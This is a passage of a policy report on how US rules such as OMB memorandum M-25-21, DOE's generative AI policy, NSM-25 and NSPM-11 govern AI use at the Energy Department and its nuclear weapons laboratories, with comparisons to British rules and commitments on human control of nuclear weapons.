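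The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If the report's author had only guessed at the purchases after seeing the same satellite image, the report would add no evidence. The odds would then rise by a factor of 500, giving a probability of about 5% instead of 50%. Software that collects thousands of documents could easily count the same evidence twice, as with repeated rumours in emergency alerts.

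The other numbers are also uncertain, because few countries have run secret weapons programmes for a model to learn from, and a government can change the features that revealed earlier ones. A confidence score of 50% should therefore lead to more investigation rather than an accusation.

An analyst would first check that the original image and documents show the right place at the right time, then look for an ordinary explanation, such as a chemical plant that needs similar equipment. If none fits, the analyst can ask for evidence that the model hasn't used, such as a new image or, where inspectors have access, a dust sample from the site. These checks are slow, but a false accusation could start a diplomatic crisis. Analysts should also examine some randomly chosen sites that the system didn't flag, as in Manoharan's method for checking power grids.

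The Federation of American Scientists lists support for verification and "bounded monitoring" among the lower-risk nuclear uses of AI, but warns against extending such tools to more sensitive decisions. It also notes that AI could help an attacker find nuclear weapons that a country has hidden so that it can retaliate. A government that expected to lose its weapons this way might feel pressure to use them first. Image-analysis software that can find a secret weapons plant might also help to find a mobile missile launcher, so better detection could discourage new weapons programmes but make existing nuclear powers more nervous.

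## Rules for the Energy Department's unclassified uses

DOE must test an unclassified AI tool and assess its risks if the tool's output is "a principal basis" for decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set this requirement in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memorandum replaced a Biden administration memorandum in April 2025.

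### What counts as high-impact

OMB calls these uses "high-impact AI". The decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, credit, jobs and similar programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
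- strategic assets, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

A use can be high-impact even if a person approves every decision. But a tool can contribute to a safety decision without being high-impact if the decision is based mainly on something else. Suppose software predicts that a pump will fail, and an engineer decides whether to shut it down. The prediction is a principal basis for the decision if the engineer normally follows it, but probably not if the engineer inspects the pump and goes by what the inspection finds.

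OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume are high-impact. Several fit DOE's work, including emergency services, the security of government facilities, and the design or testing of equipment that would be dangerous if it failed. An official who concludes that a listed use isn't high-impact must send a written explanation to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

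The presumption applies only to AI "that serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", so it is weaker than it looks. It gives little guidance on the hardest question, how much a decision depends on the AI. Agencies put 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not to be" in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026). Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that many agencies gave "principal basis" as their reason. She considers the definition "extremely narrow".

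Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer, but it would also cover a search tool that an engineer consults once, which might leave reviewers less time for the dangerous cases. OMB could avoid this by using Friedler's question only for the 15 listed kinds of use.

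### The minimum practices

Agencies must follow seven practices for each high-impact use. The table shows what these practices could involve for the Dataminr software that alerts DOE to incidents around its sites, if DOE treated it as high-impact.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Possible step for the alert tool |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect real conditions, and a plan to reduce risks | Run messages from past fires and false rumours through the software |
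| Impact assessment | A written account of the purpose, data, effects and costs, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Compare the tool with DOE's other ways of learning about incidents |
| Monitoring | Continued testing and periodic human review | Look for incidents that the tool missed |
| Training | Regular training on the particular tool | Teach officers how often alerts are false |
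| Human oversight | Oversight that suits the use, with a fail-safe where practicable | Keep a separate way for people to report incidents |
| Remedies | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | Probably none, since an alert doesn't decide anyone's rights or benefits |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | Let sites report false or late alerts |

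An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data must test the tool another way. It can query the service and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The independent reviewer of the impact assessment works for the agency but must not have helped develop the tool.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and they must safely stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their public inventories around the deadline. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label, which also removes the obligation to follow the practices. FedScoop didn't name the agencies.

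A pilot project can go ahead without following all seven practices if it is limited in scale and length and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still follow the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular tool, after deciding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must confirm every year that the waiver is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. If the use is too sensitive to disclose, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) still requires the agency to publish the number of practices it has waived.

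The ground about critical operations could become easier to meet as staff come to depend on a tool. If an office has stopped monitoring incidents in any other way, switching off its alert software for lack of testing would be a serious impediment. An untested tool could also do the most harm when staff depend on it this heavily.

### Contractors, research and classified systems

M-25-21 leaves out much of the AI at the weapons laboratories. It doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, which has its own rules. It also exempts basic and applied research, unless the purpose of the research is to develop a particular AI application for an agency to use.

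It is less clear whether OMB's memorandum covers contractors. Its legal definition of "agency" excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, including laboratories that do national defence research and production. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia fit that description. Yet the memorandum applies to AI that is developed, used or acquired "by or on behalf of" an agency, and a laboratory that runs a tool for DOE seems to be acting on DOE's behalf. The question matters because contractors employ about 97% of NNSA's workforce.

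On a plain reading, the memorandum would apply to some of the tools in earlier sections as follows:

| Tool | Does M-25-21 apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dataminr alerts | Yes | DOE uses the software in its own operations |
| PermitAI | Probably | The laboratory developed it for federal reviewers |
| LUMINA, the power-grid model | Probably not yet | It is still research, and many of its likely users are outside government |
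| AI for Livermore's plutonium safety analysis | Unclear | A contractor runs the laboratory, but DOE requires the analysis |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | No | The computer is on a classified network |

Where the memorandum applies, DOE needs to follow the seven practices only for high-impact uses. An environmental reviewer who uses PermitAI to find old documents and then reads them is probably not relying on the AI as a principal basis for a decision.

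The Livermore safety analysis is the most troubling case. An AI error there could affect workers who handle plutonium, and OMB wrote its list with subjects like the design and safety of hazardous equipment in mind. DOE could remove the doubt by writing the seven practices into the laboratories' contracts.

### How a tool goes through DOE's procedure

Suppose a headquarters office wants to use AI to watch security cameras and alert guards to intruders. The Department of Energy's compliance plan of October 2025 sets out what should happen:

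1. **Report.** The office reports the use, either when it plans the project or in the annual inventory.
2. **Checklist.** The office goes through a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact. Facility security is on OMB's list, so the answer should be yes unless the guards' decisions rest mainly on something else.
3. **Advice.** The High-Impact AI Working Group, which wrote the checklist and has members from across DOE, recommends how to manage the risks. DOE then works with the office to settle the classification and confirm that it follows the minimum practices.
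4. **Waiver or termination.** If the office can't follow a practice, the Chief AI Officer decides whether to grant a waiver or end the use.

The procedure depends heavily on the first step, in which the office reports its own use. Purchases have a partial backup, because the Chief Information Officer's staff review plans to buy software and will ask for the checklist. But they would have no purchase to review if the office's own programmers built the camera tool, or if a supplier added AI to a system DOE already owned.

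The same staff also check the annual inventory before it goes to OMB. This should catch mistakes in the entries, but unreported uses are harder to find. In its plan, DOE said it would develop more processes for uses that arise between inventories. An auditor from GAO or DOE's inspector general could test the procedure by searching a random sample of DOE's software for unreported AI and by independently applying the checklist to uses that offices had classed as ordinary.

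The AI Governance Board oversees the department's AI policy and settles disputes that lower-level groups can't resolve. The Deputy Secretary chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. It must meet "at least annually", though its leaders can call more meetings. Meeting once a year may be enough to review a strategy, but a supplier could replace a new model before the board settles a dispute about it.

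All board members must be federal employees. People from the laboratories and other contractors can advise the board individually but can't take part in its decisions. This stops contractors from setting rules for their own work. But many of DOE's AI specialists work at the laboratories, so the board depends on outside advice for much of its technical knowledge.

The Chief AI Officer's position is more awkward because OMB gives the officer both the job of promoting AI across the agency and the power to waive safeguards. Combining these roles means the person making decisions understands the technology and is senior enough to stop a project. But an officer whose success depends on wider adoption has a reason to grant waivers freely, so someone with no responsibility for adoption should check a sample of them.

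### The generative AI policy

DOE said in its compliance plan that it would write a policy on generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content. It approved the policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 29 December 2025, which was 270 days after M-25-21 and the last day OMB allowed.

The policy is stricter than the compliance plan because the Chief AI Officer must approve every high-impact use of generative AI before an office deploys it, not only the uses that need a waiver. An office also needs approval to use an existing tool for a new high-impact purpose. For example, a chatbot that DOE had approved for summarising reports would need another approval before staff relied on it to rank safety hazards. These requirements took effect on 2 April 2026, and offices had to make older uses comply or stop them.

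DOE's rule for pilots is also narrower than OMB's. It allows a faster review for high-impact pilots only if they involve no sensitive data or critical operations.

For everyday uses, the policy makes staff responsible for the accuracy and completeness of any AI output they rely on, and requires them to check it in proportion to the risk. It describes checks for factual errors, relevance and invented content, but doesn't explain how to look for omissions, which are the harder problem in a document such as a safety analysis. DOE gave itself six months to set training requirements, which could fill this gap.

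The policy has other limits:

- **Contractors.** They remain under existing policies, including OMB's directives, so the policy doesn't settle whether M-25-21 covers the laboratories.
- **Research.** The policy exempts research unless its purpose is to develop applications for "the Department's or our Nation's use, such as the Genesis Mission". This brings in more research than OMB's wording does, but laboratory contractors do much of the Genesis work.
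- **Other kinds of AI.** One sentence requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for any "high-impact AI use case", but the policy as a whole is about generative AI. Camera software that only classifies images may fall outside it.
- **Incidents.** Staff must report unexpected incidents that have "a legal or binding significant effect". An error that someone catches just in time might have no such effect, though it would be useful evidence about the tool.

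The Chief AI Officer can audit any exceptions to the requirements. As the same officer grants them, this is a weak check.

### What the 2025 inventory shows

The Department of Energy (DOE) listed 340 uses in its *2025 AI Use Case Inventory*, which anyone can download. That is far more than in 2024, but DOE's totals have risen and fallen for reasons that may have little to do with how much AI it uses.

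| Inventory | DOE's reported uses | Change |
|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | About 45 | |
| 2023 | About 180 | Four times the previous total |
| 2024 | About 79 | Down by more than half |
| 2025 | 340 | Up 330% |

The figures for 2022 and 2024 are calculated from the reported changes. DOE attributed the 2023 rise to clearer White House guidance on what to report, according to FedScoop's *Increase in Energy’s reported AI uses reflects ‘enhanced’ guidance from White House* (2023). Many of the uses it reported that year had begun between 2017 and 2023, so not all were new. Research makes the totals particularly confusing. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 in 2025, which the agency told FedScoop reflected a change in reporting, including the addition of research it had previously left out. A similar change may explain at least part of DOE's 330% rise.

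The 340 uses include tools that DOE is still developing or testing and some that it has retired. Across the government, nearly 60% of uses whose stage was known were in development or pilots, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). If DOE is typical, it has far fewer than 340 tools in regular use.

Agencies can report 20 common uses collectively, including writing code, searching agency information and "generating first drafts of documents". The drafting category could cover both a routine memo and a nuclear safety analysis. OMB requires a separate entry if the agency considers a use high-impact, but if DOE classed the safety analysis as ordinary drafting, the public might not learn about that use.

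DOE classed 29 of its uses, or 8.5%, as high-impact, compared with 12.3% across the government. DOE still had the fourth-largest number of any agency. A department that does a lot of research will have many tools that don't yet affect any decision, so a low share isn't necessarily a sign of evasion.

The 2024 inventory used a different test, which required agencies to identify uses that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes affecting rights or safety. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 of those flagged in 2024 were still labeled high-impact in 2025, while 32 were not. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The 32 included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. Another eight uses gained the label.

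The new definition therefore seems to have changed the status of only a minority of older uses. Its effect on new uses is harder to measure because no agency has classified them under both tests. DOE's shares for the two years would be hard to compare anyway, since its total more than quadrupled.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risks. That figure covers the whole government, and DOE may have done better or worse. Agencies began publishing their inventories in January, before the minimum practices became compulsory in April, so a blank entry doesn't prove that an agency broke the rules on testing or oversight.

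An outsider would learn fairly little even from a complete entry. OMB asks nine questions about risk, and most are multiple choice. For example, an agency has to say whether it tested a tool, but not how many errors it found. Adding the error rate and the date of the last test would make the inventory much more useful, with little extra work for an agency that had done the test.

### Is the emergency-alert tool high-impact?

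DOE's inventory entry for the Dataminr tool has no risk information. The entry is incomplete if DOE classed the tool as high-impact, but not if DOE considered it ordinary. FedScoop didn't report which classification DOE had given it.

There is a good case that the tool is high-impact. Emergency services are on OMB's list, and DOE describes the tool's purpose as "emergency services facilitation". A late response to a fire near a nuclear site could endanger people's health and safety. Under OMB's wording, the output also need only be "a" principal basis, so an alert could qualify even if an officer considered other evidence too.

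DOE could reply that an alert only prompts someone to look into an incident. If an officer phones the site about a possible fire, the decision whether to send help is based on what staff there report.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has dealt with a similar problem in hiring. Its memorandum of 27 August 2026, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, applies OMB's test to software that helps choose staff. According to MeriTalk, the memorandum explains when an independent review can keep AI from being the principal basis for a decision. It doesn't govern emergency alerts, but the same reasoning would help DOE if officers actually check each alert before acting.

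That reasoning works less well for incidents the software misses, because nobody phones a site without an alert. OMB's discussion of AI risks includes cases in which an application "silently declines to take an action". If officers rely on Dataminr to learn of incidents, a missing alert could be the main reason they don't respond.

The tool's classification should therefore depend on how else DOE would learn of a release or accident. The tool may not be high-impact for releases at DOE's own sites, because contractors must report those anyway, but it is more likely to be high-impact for accidents elsewhere.

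DOE uses one tool for all these incidents, so treating it as high-impact would be safer. Most of the required steps would be useful anyway. If DOE decides the tool falls within OMB's emergency-services category but isn't high-impact, it must publish a summary of its reasons, which would let outsiders see what backup DOE is relying on.

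## Rules and outside scrutiny for national-security uses

OMB's memorandum on ordinary AI uses doesn't apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes classified computers and systems used for weapons or intelligence. From October 2024 to June 2026, these systems had similar rules of their own. President Trump then rescinded those rules and told officials to write new ones.

### The 2024 rules

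President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), which officials call NSM-25, directed agencies to adopt AI while protecting safety and civil rights. It also gave DOE 180 days to start a trial of federated training, the method the weapons laboratories used for their Chandler prototype.

The White House's companion document, *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set out the detailed rules. It listed nine prohibited uses. Some were already illegal, such as using AI to suppress free speech unlawfully. The list also set additional limits, such as barring agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained supervisors, or from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader. It also prohibited removing the human role in presidential decisions about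 nuclear weapons.

As in OMB's rules, a use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including to safety or national security. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following twelve practices for these uses. They had to test the AI in a realistic setting, train its operators and guard against automation bias. They also had to show that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and reject it if the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Where feasible, someone who hadn't helped develop the system had to evaluate it.

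An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive a practice for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days. Each agency also had to send the adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses.

### Applying them to a warhead model

The framework did not fit warhead work well. Agencies had to presume that AI was high-impact if it significantly influenced the design or testing of sensitive nuclear materials and devices "that could be at risk of being unintentionally weaponizable". Warheads are intentionally built as weapons, so this item seems to have been aimed at other things, such as material for research or medicine.

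A surrogate model used in the yearly warhead assessment would probably still have met the general definition, because a wrong prediction could leave an unreliable warhead in the stockpile. But the framework exempted research on the same terms as M-25-21, so a physicist exploring whether a surrogate could reproduce a simulation might have been exempt, while colleagues who used the same surrogate for the assessment would not have been.

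Those colleagues would then have had to test the surrogate realistically, which is hard to do for a detonation. An independent evaluator could at least have asked how much the warhead differed from the cases in the surrogate's training data.

Outsiders can't tell how well DOE followed these rules. The inventories went to the White House, and the framework required only limited publication, such as yearly totals of waivers.

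### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which included the framework. The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors.

The replacement, NSPM-11, is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Its policy has four pillars:

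- **Adoption.** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give national-security staff the most advanced commercial models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They should adapt commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and can build their own where commercial products are unsuitable.
- **Assurance.** They must test AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This pillar also contains the ban on vendors disabling a system.
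- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads are responsible for keeping AI use lawful and for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance.

The memorandum defines its technical terms. "Robustness" is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for a surrogate model used on an unfamiliar design. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. Staff using a surrogate can do this only if they have another way to check its numbers. The memorandum doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how much testing is enough.

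The Secretary of Energy has several specific duties:

- develop AI for national-security missions through the Genesis Mission, with no deadline
- help plan secure computing centres and a range for testing AI, by 3 September 2026
- form security partnerships with AI companies, by 3 October
- start exchanges of data and AI models with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, by 3 October
- bring DOE's own policies into line with the new guidance, then review them every year

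Sharing AI models could save agencies from building the same model several times. But a model's parameters can reveal some of its training data, so NNSA couldn't safely share a model trained on warhead records with staff who weren't cleared to see those records.

The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence also had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI. NSPM-11 doesn't name the Secretary of Energy for this task, although the Energy Department's weapons laboratories have spent decades judging simulations they can't fully test. Methods written for military and intelligence tools may not suit a surrogate model of warhead physics.

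OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for these systems, had until 3 September to replace the 2024 framework. Their new policy was to govern AI in national security systems, include reporting requirements, and match OMB's rules for other systems, including M-25-21, as far as appropriate. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was due the same day. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the policy, so DOE could be following rules that the public hasn't seen.

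If the policy copies M-25-21, DOE will again have to test high-impact uses and get an independent review of each impact assessment. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, and none of its seven practices is specifically about automation bias.

| Subject | 2024 framework | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine | No list, but bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
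| High-impact uses | A definition and a list | Left to the new policy | Dropped unless the policy restores them |
| Safeguards | Twelve practices | A general duty to test, with details left to later guidance | Detail dropped |
| Inventory | Yearly, to the national security adviser | Reporting left to the new policy | Dropped unless the policy restores it |
| Human responsibility | Clear accountability for AI-based decisions | Accountability through the chain of command | Kept |
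| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive to be updated, then reviewed yearly | Added |
| Vendors' control of AI | No equivalent ban | No disabling or unapproved changes | Added |
| Model exchanges and test range | Not covered | Ordered, with the range dependent on funding | Added |

### How much has changed

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that NSPM-11 has no equivalent to the 2024 framework's concrete steps for agencies to protect people's rights. This description is fair, though the policy from OMB and the committee could restore many of the steps. EPIC also criticises NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because the protections also cover some noncitizens.

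Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 has some of the clearest commitments on civil liberties in any US policy on AI, but no dedicated body or reporting requirement to enforce them, so commanders and agency heads have to police themselves.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, includes separate, more favourable assessments by two former officials, Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for new technologies, sees "more continuity than change". He notes that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to remain responsible for military AI, and that NSPM-11 keeps that principle. His main doubt is whether this White House will respect the checks that make accountability work.

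Horowitz seems right about the principles and EPIC about the procedures, which probably matter more for the weapons laboratories. A laboratory director would be responsible for a bad warhead assessment under either memorandum, but under the 2024 framework an independent evaluator was also supposed to examine a high-impact model before anyone relied on it. The laboratories still have red teams that challenge each yearly assessment, but these teams review conclusions about warheads and may not examine every model behind them.

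Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, sees NSPM-11 as bringing testing in-house. The Biden administration relied on NIST, a civilian agency, to run voluntary tests of the most capable models. NSPM-11 makes testing part of the government's contracts and gives national-security agencies their own testing methods and facilities.

This contrast fits nuclear risk less well, because NSM-25 had already excluded that risk from NIST's work and put DOE in charge of it. The tests also have different purposes, since NIST's AI centre still checks whether companies' models could be dangerous, while a laboratory testing a tool for its own use needs to know whether the tool gives the right answers.

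Nguyen wants Congress to put the testing and accountability requirements into law, along with the ban on unlawful surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons. A law is harder to discard than a memorandum, which a President can replace in a day, as happened with NSM-25. But a law also takes longer to correct when the technology changes, so Congress would do better to require testing and reporting than to specify particular tests.

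### Does Directive 3000.09 reach NNSA?

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons don't apply to NNSA, which is part of DOE. The current public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers the armed forces and other bodies within the Department of Defense.

The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't ban these weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles, are exempt if an operator supervises them.

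Most AI at the weapons laboratories would fall outside the directive even if it applied to NNSA. A language model that helps engineers design a warhead part doesn't select targets, and the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. It also excludes unarmed vehicles, such as the Aires Tide test vehicle. If the Pentagon built a missile that chose its own targets, the directive would cover it regardless of who designed the warhead.

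NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for clearer definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. No revised text appears to have been made public since. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it.

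CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, which is to treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. The directive would then cover software that finds and ranks targets but doesn't fire anything. It still wouldn't cover NNSA unless the Pentagon and DOE agreed to extend it across departments.

The military's targeting doctrine suggests that the Pentagon expects AI to act with more autonomy. A revision approved in April refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

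### What other departments have issued

The new rules issued since June come from individual departments. A Pentagon instruction on software took effect on 8 September, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

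NNSA doesn't have to follow this instruction, but the record-keeping would be useful for its simulation codes. If staff discovered that a model kept making the same mistake, they could use the records to find all the code it had written. Without records, they might have to search the entire program.

The Department of Homeland Security's revised directive, which covers national security systems, now lets its Chief AI Officer waive any of the department's AI requirements, including bans on particular uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. A waiver must comply with the law and government-wide policy, but that condition weakened in June, when the government-wide list of prohibited uses disappeared. DOE could adopt a similar waiver unless the new policy for national security systems prevents it.

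### Who can examine classified AI

Classified work isn't closed to Congress or government auditors. The armed services committees authorise NNSA's weapons programmes, appropriations subcommittees fund them, and the intelligence committees oversee DOE's intelligence office. Each outside body has different powers:

| Body | What it may see | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Classified programmes within their remit; staff need clearances | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Enforcement can take years if the President resists |
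| Government Accountability Office | Agency records, with some exceptions for intelligence | Records, through a court if necessary | Its recommendations aren't binding |
| DOE's inspector general | DOE and NNSA records, and contractors' records of their government work | Documents, by subpoena | Can't order DOE to stop using a tool |

Legal powers don't guarantee quick access to information. When GAO sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for records of his energy task force, a judge dismissed the case. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also has a legal right to information, but DOE has refused requests for it. An inspector general works inside the department and may find problems sooner, but the President can remove one, and President Trump fired more than a dozen across the government in January 2025.

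A cleared auditor could learn a lot about the accuracy of surrogate predictions without being a weapons designer. The auditor could randomly choose 50 of the predictions that staff used in the latest warhead assessment and have the laboratory run the full simulation for each. If none is badly wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the surrogate predictions used in the assessment are. The results would also show whether the errors were larger for some warheads than for others.

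This wouldn't reveal a mistake in the simulation itself. To find one, the auditor would need physicists who could compare the simulation with experiments. Congress or NNSA could ask JASON, a group of independent scientists with security clearances that has reviewed NNSA's research on how plutonium ages.

The auditor also has to know that a model exists. Even under the 2024 rules, the classified inventories went to the White House, not to Congress. If a law required NNSA to send the armed services committees a list of the AI used in warhead assessments, with the date and result of each model's last test, the committees would have a much better starting point than occasional briefings give them.

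### Congress and the laboratories' contractors

Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised aggressive oversight. They will then be able to issue subpoenas, which they can't do alone in the minority.

On 16 November 2026, the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to appear before Congress. Four days later, the President ordered contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications it considers privileged, according to CBS News' *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*.

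The order applies to every federal contractor and subcontractor. As written, that includes the companies that run Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and the companies that supply the laboratories' AI. Since contractors employ most of NNSA's workforce, a committee investigating an AI tool at a weapons laboratory would probably need information from a contractor.

A company must report a congressional request even if the information isn't privileged, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information*. A company that doesn't comply could lose its contract and be excluded from future federal work. The administration argues that coordination will protect confidential information and avoid duplicate legal disputes. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, warns that a company could be caught between these penalties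 and a contempt case for defying a valid subpoena. No court has yet ruled on the order.

The order may change little for nuclear secrets, because the laboratories' contractors already needed DOE's permission to release them. It could matter more for unclassified but embarrassing information, such as the number of errors in an AI-drafted safety analysis or the real cost of installing a model. A company that depends on a single federal contract has a strong reason to be cautious about what it discloses, even though the order doesn't prohibit all disclosure.

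### The defence bill for 2027

In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The rules largely follow a proposal by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

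The bill would put the Pentagon's existing reviews of autonomous weapons into law and define what human judgement requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The bill would have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that the systems work in realistic conditions. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would make the new duty hard to carry out unless Congress restores the money.

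Another provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This is a good idea, and such a database could help the laboratories too, since DOE's reporting rule for generative AI may not cover near misses. But the Senate's rules are for the Pentagon, so NNSA would probably have to set up its own database or get permission to join the Pentagon's. So far, the committee has relied on asking for briefings about NNSA's AI.

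AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws and policies, lists a separate provision on waivers of Directive 3000.09. It would require the Secretary of Defense to tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver within 30 days and state the reason for it, the weapon involved and how long it would last. This provision too would apply only to the Pentagon.

In mid-November, the House and Senate had yet to negotiate and pass a common version of the defence bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The main obstacle was a disagreement over total military spending. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the current Congress ends in early January without passing it, the new one will have to start again.

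### Britain's rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2022. In November 2024, it issued a directive on applying them, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). The directive requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and it requires higher-level approval for the riskiest projects.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains Britain's warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in southern England. AWE is a company, but the Ministry of Defence has owned it outright since 2021. The ministry also writes Britain's military AI rules, JSP 936, and could require AWE to follow them. In the United States, the Pentagon has no such control over NNSA. It's unclear how AWE applies JSP 936 to classified warhead simulations.

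Britain also has stronger outside supervision of safety at its warhead sites. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the ministry, licenses both sites and can stop an unsafe operation. It could intervene if AWE relied on a flawed AI-drafted safety analysis, while the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can only advise DOE. But the British regulator's powers don't extend to warhead design, so neither country has an independent civil regulator for AI in that work.

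## Human control over nuclear weapons and the reliability of human checks

Only the President can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and the government has made several commitments to keep AI from taking over that decision. Some apply only to making the decision or carrying it out, while others also cover the warnings and intelligence a President would rely on.

### Four commitments

In a joint statement in July 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and intelligence that reach a leader before any decision. But the promise is political, and no court or inspector can enforce it.

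The Biden administration used similar wording in the framework that accompanied NSM-25 in October 2024. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The rule was binding, so it had more force than the joint statement.

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they didn't mention the information used to make that decision. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, called the agreement "a valuable first step" in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) but said much work remained. Two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, also discussed it as a starting point in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and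 AI*.

In December 2024, Congress adopted its own policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, as part of the annual defence authorisation act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). Congress listed three ways this could happen: through the way weapons function, the checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and the loss of "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. A positive action is something a person has to do before an order goes ahead, so a system that launched unless someone stopped it would break this principle.

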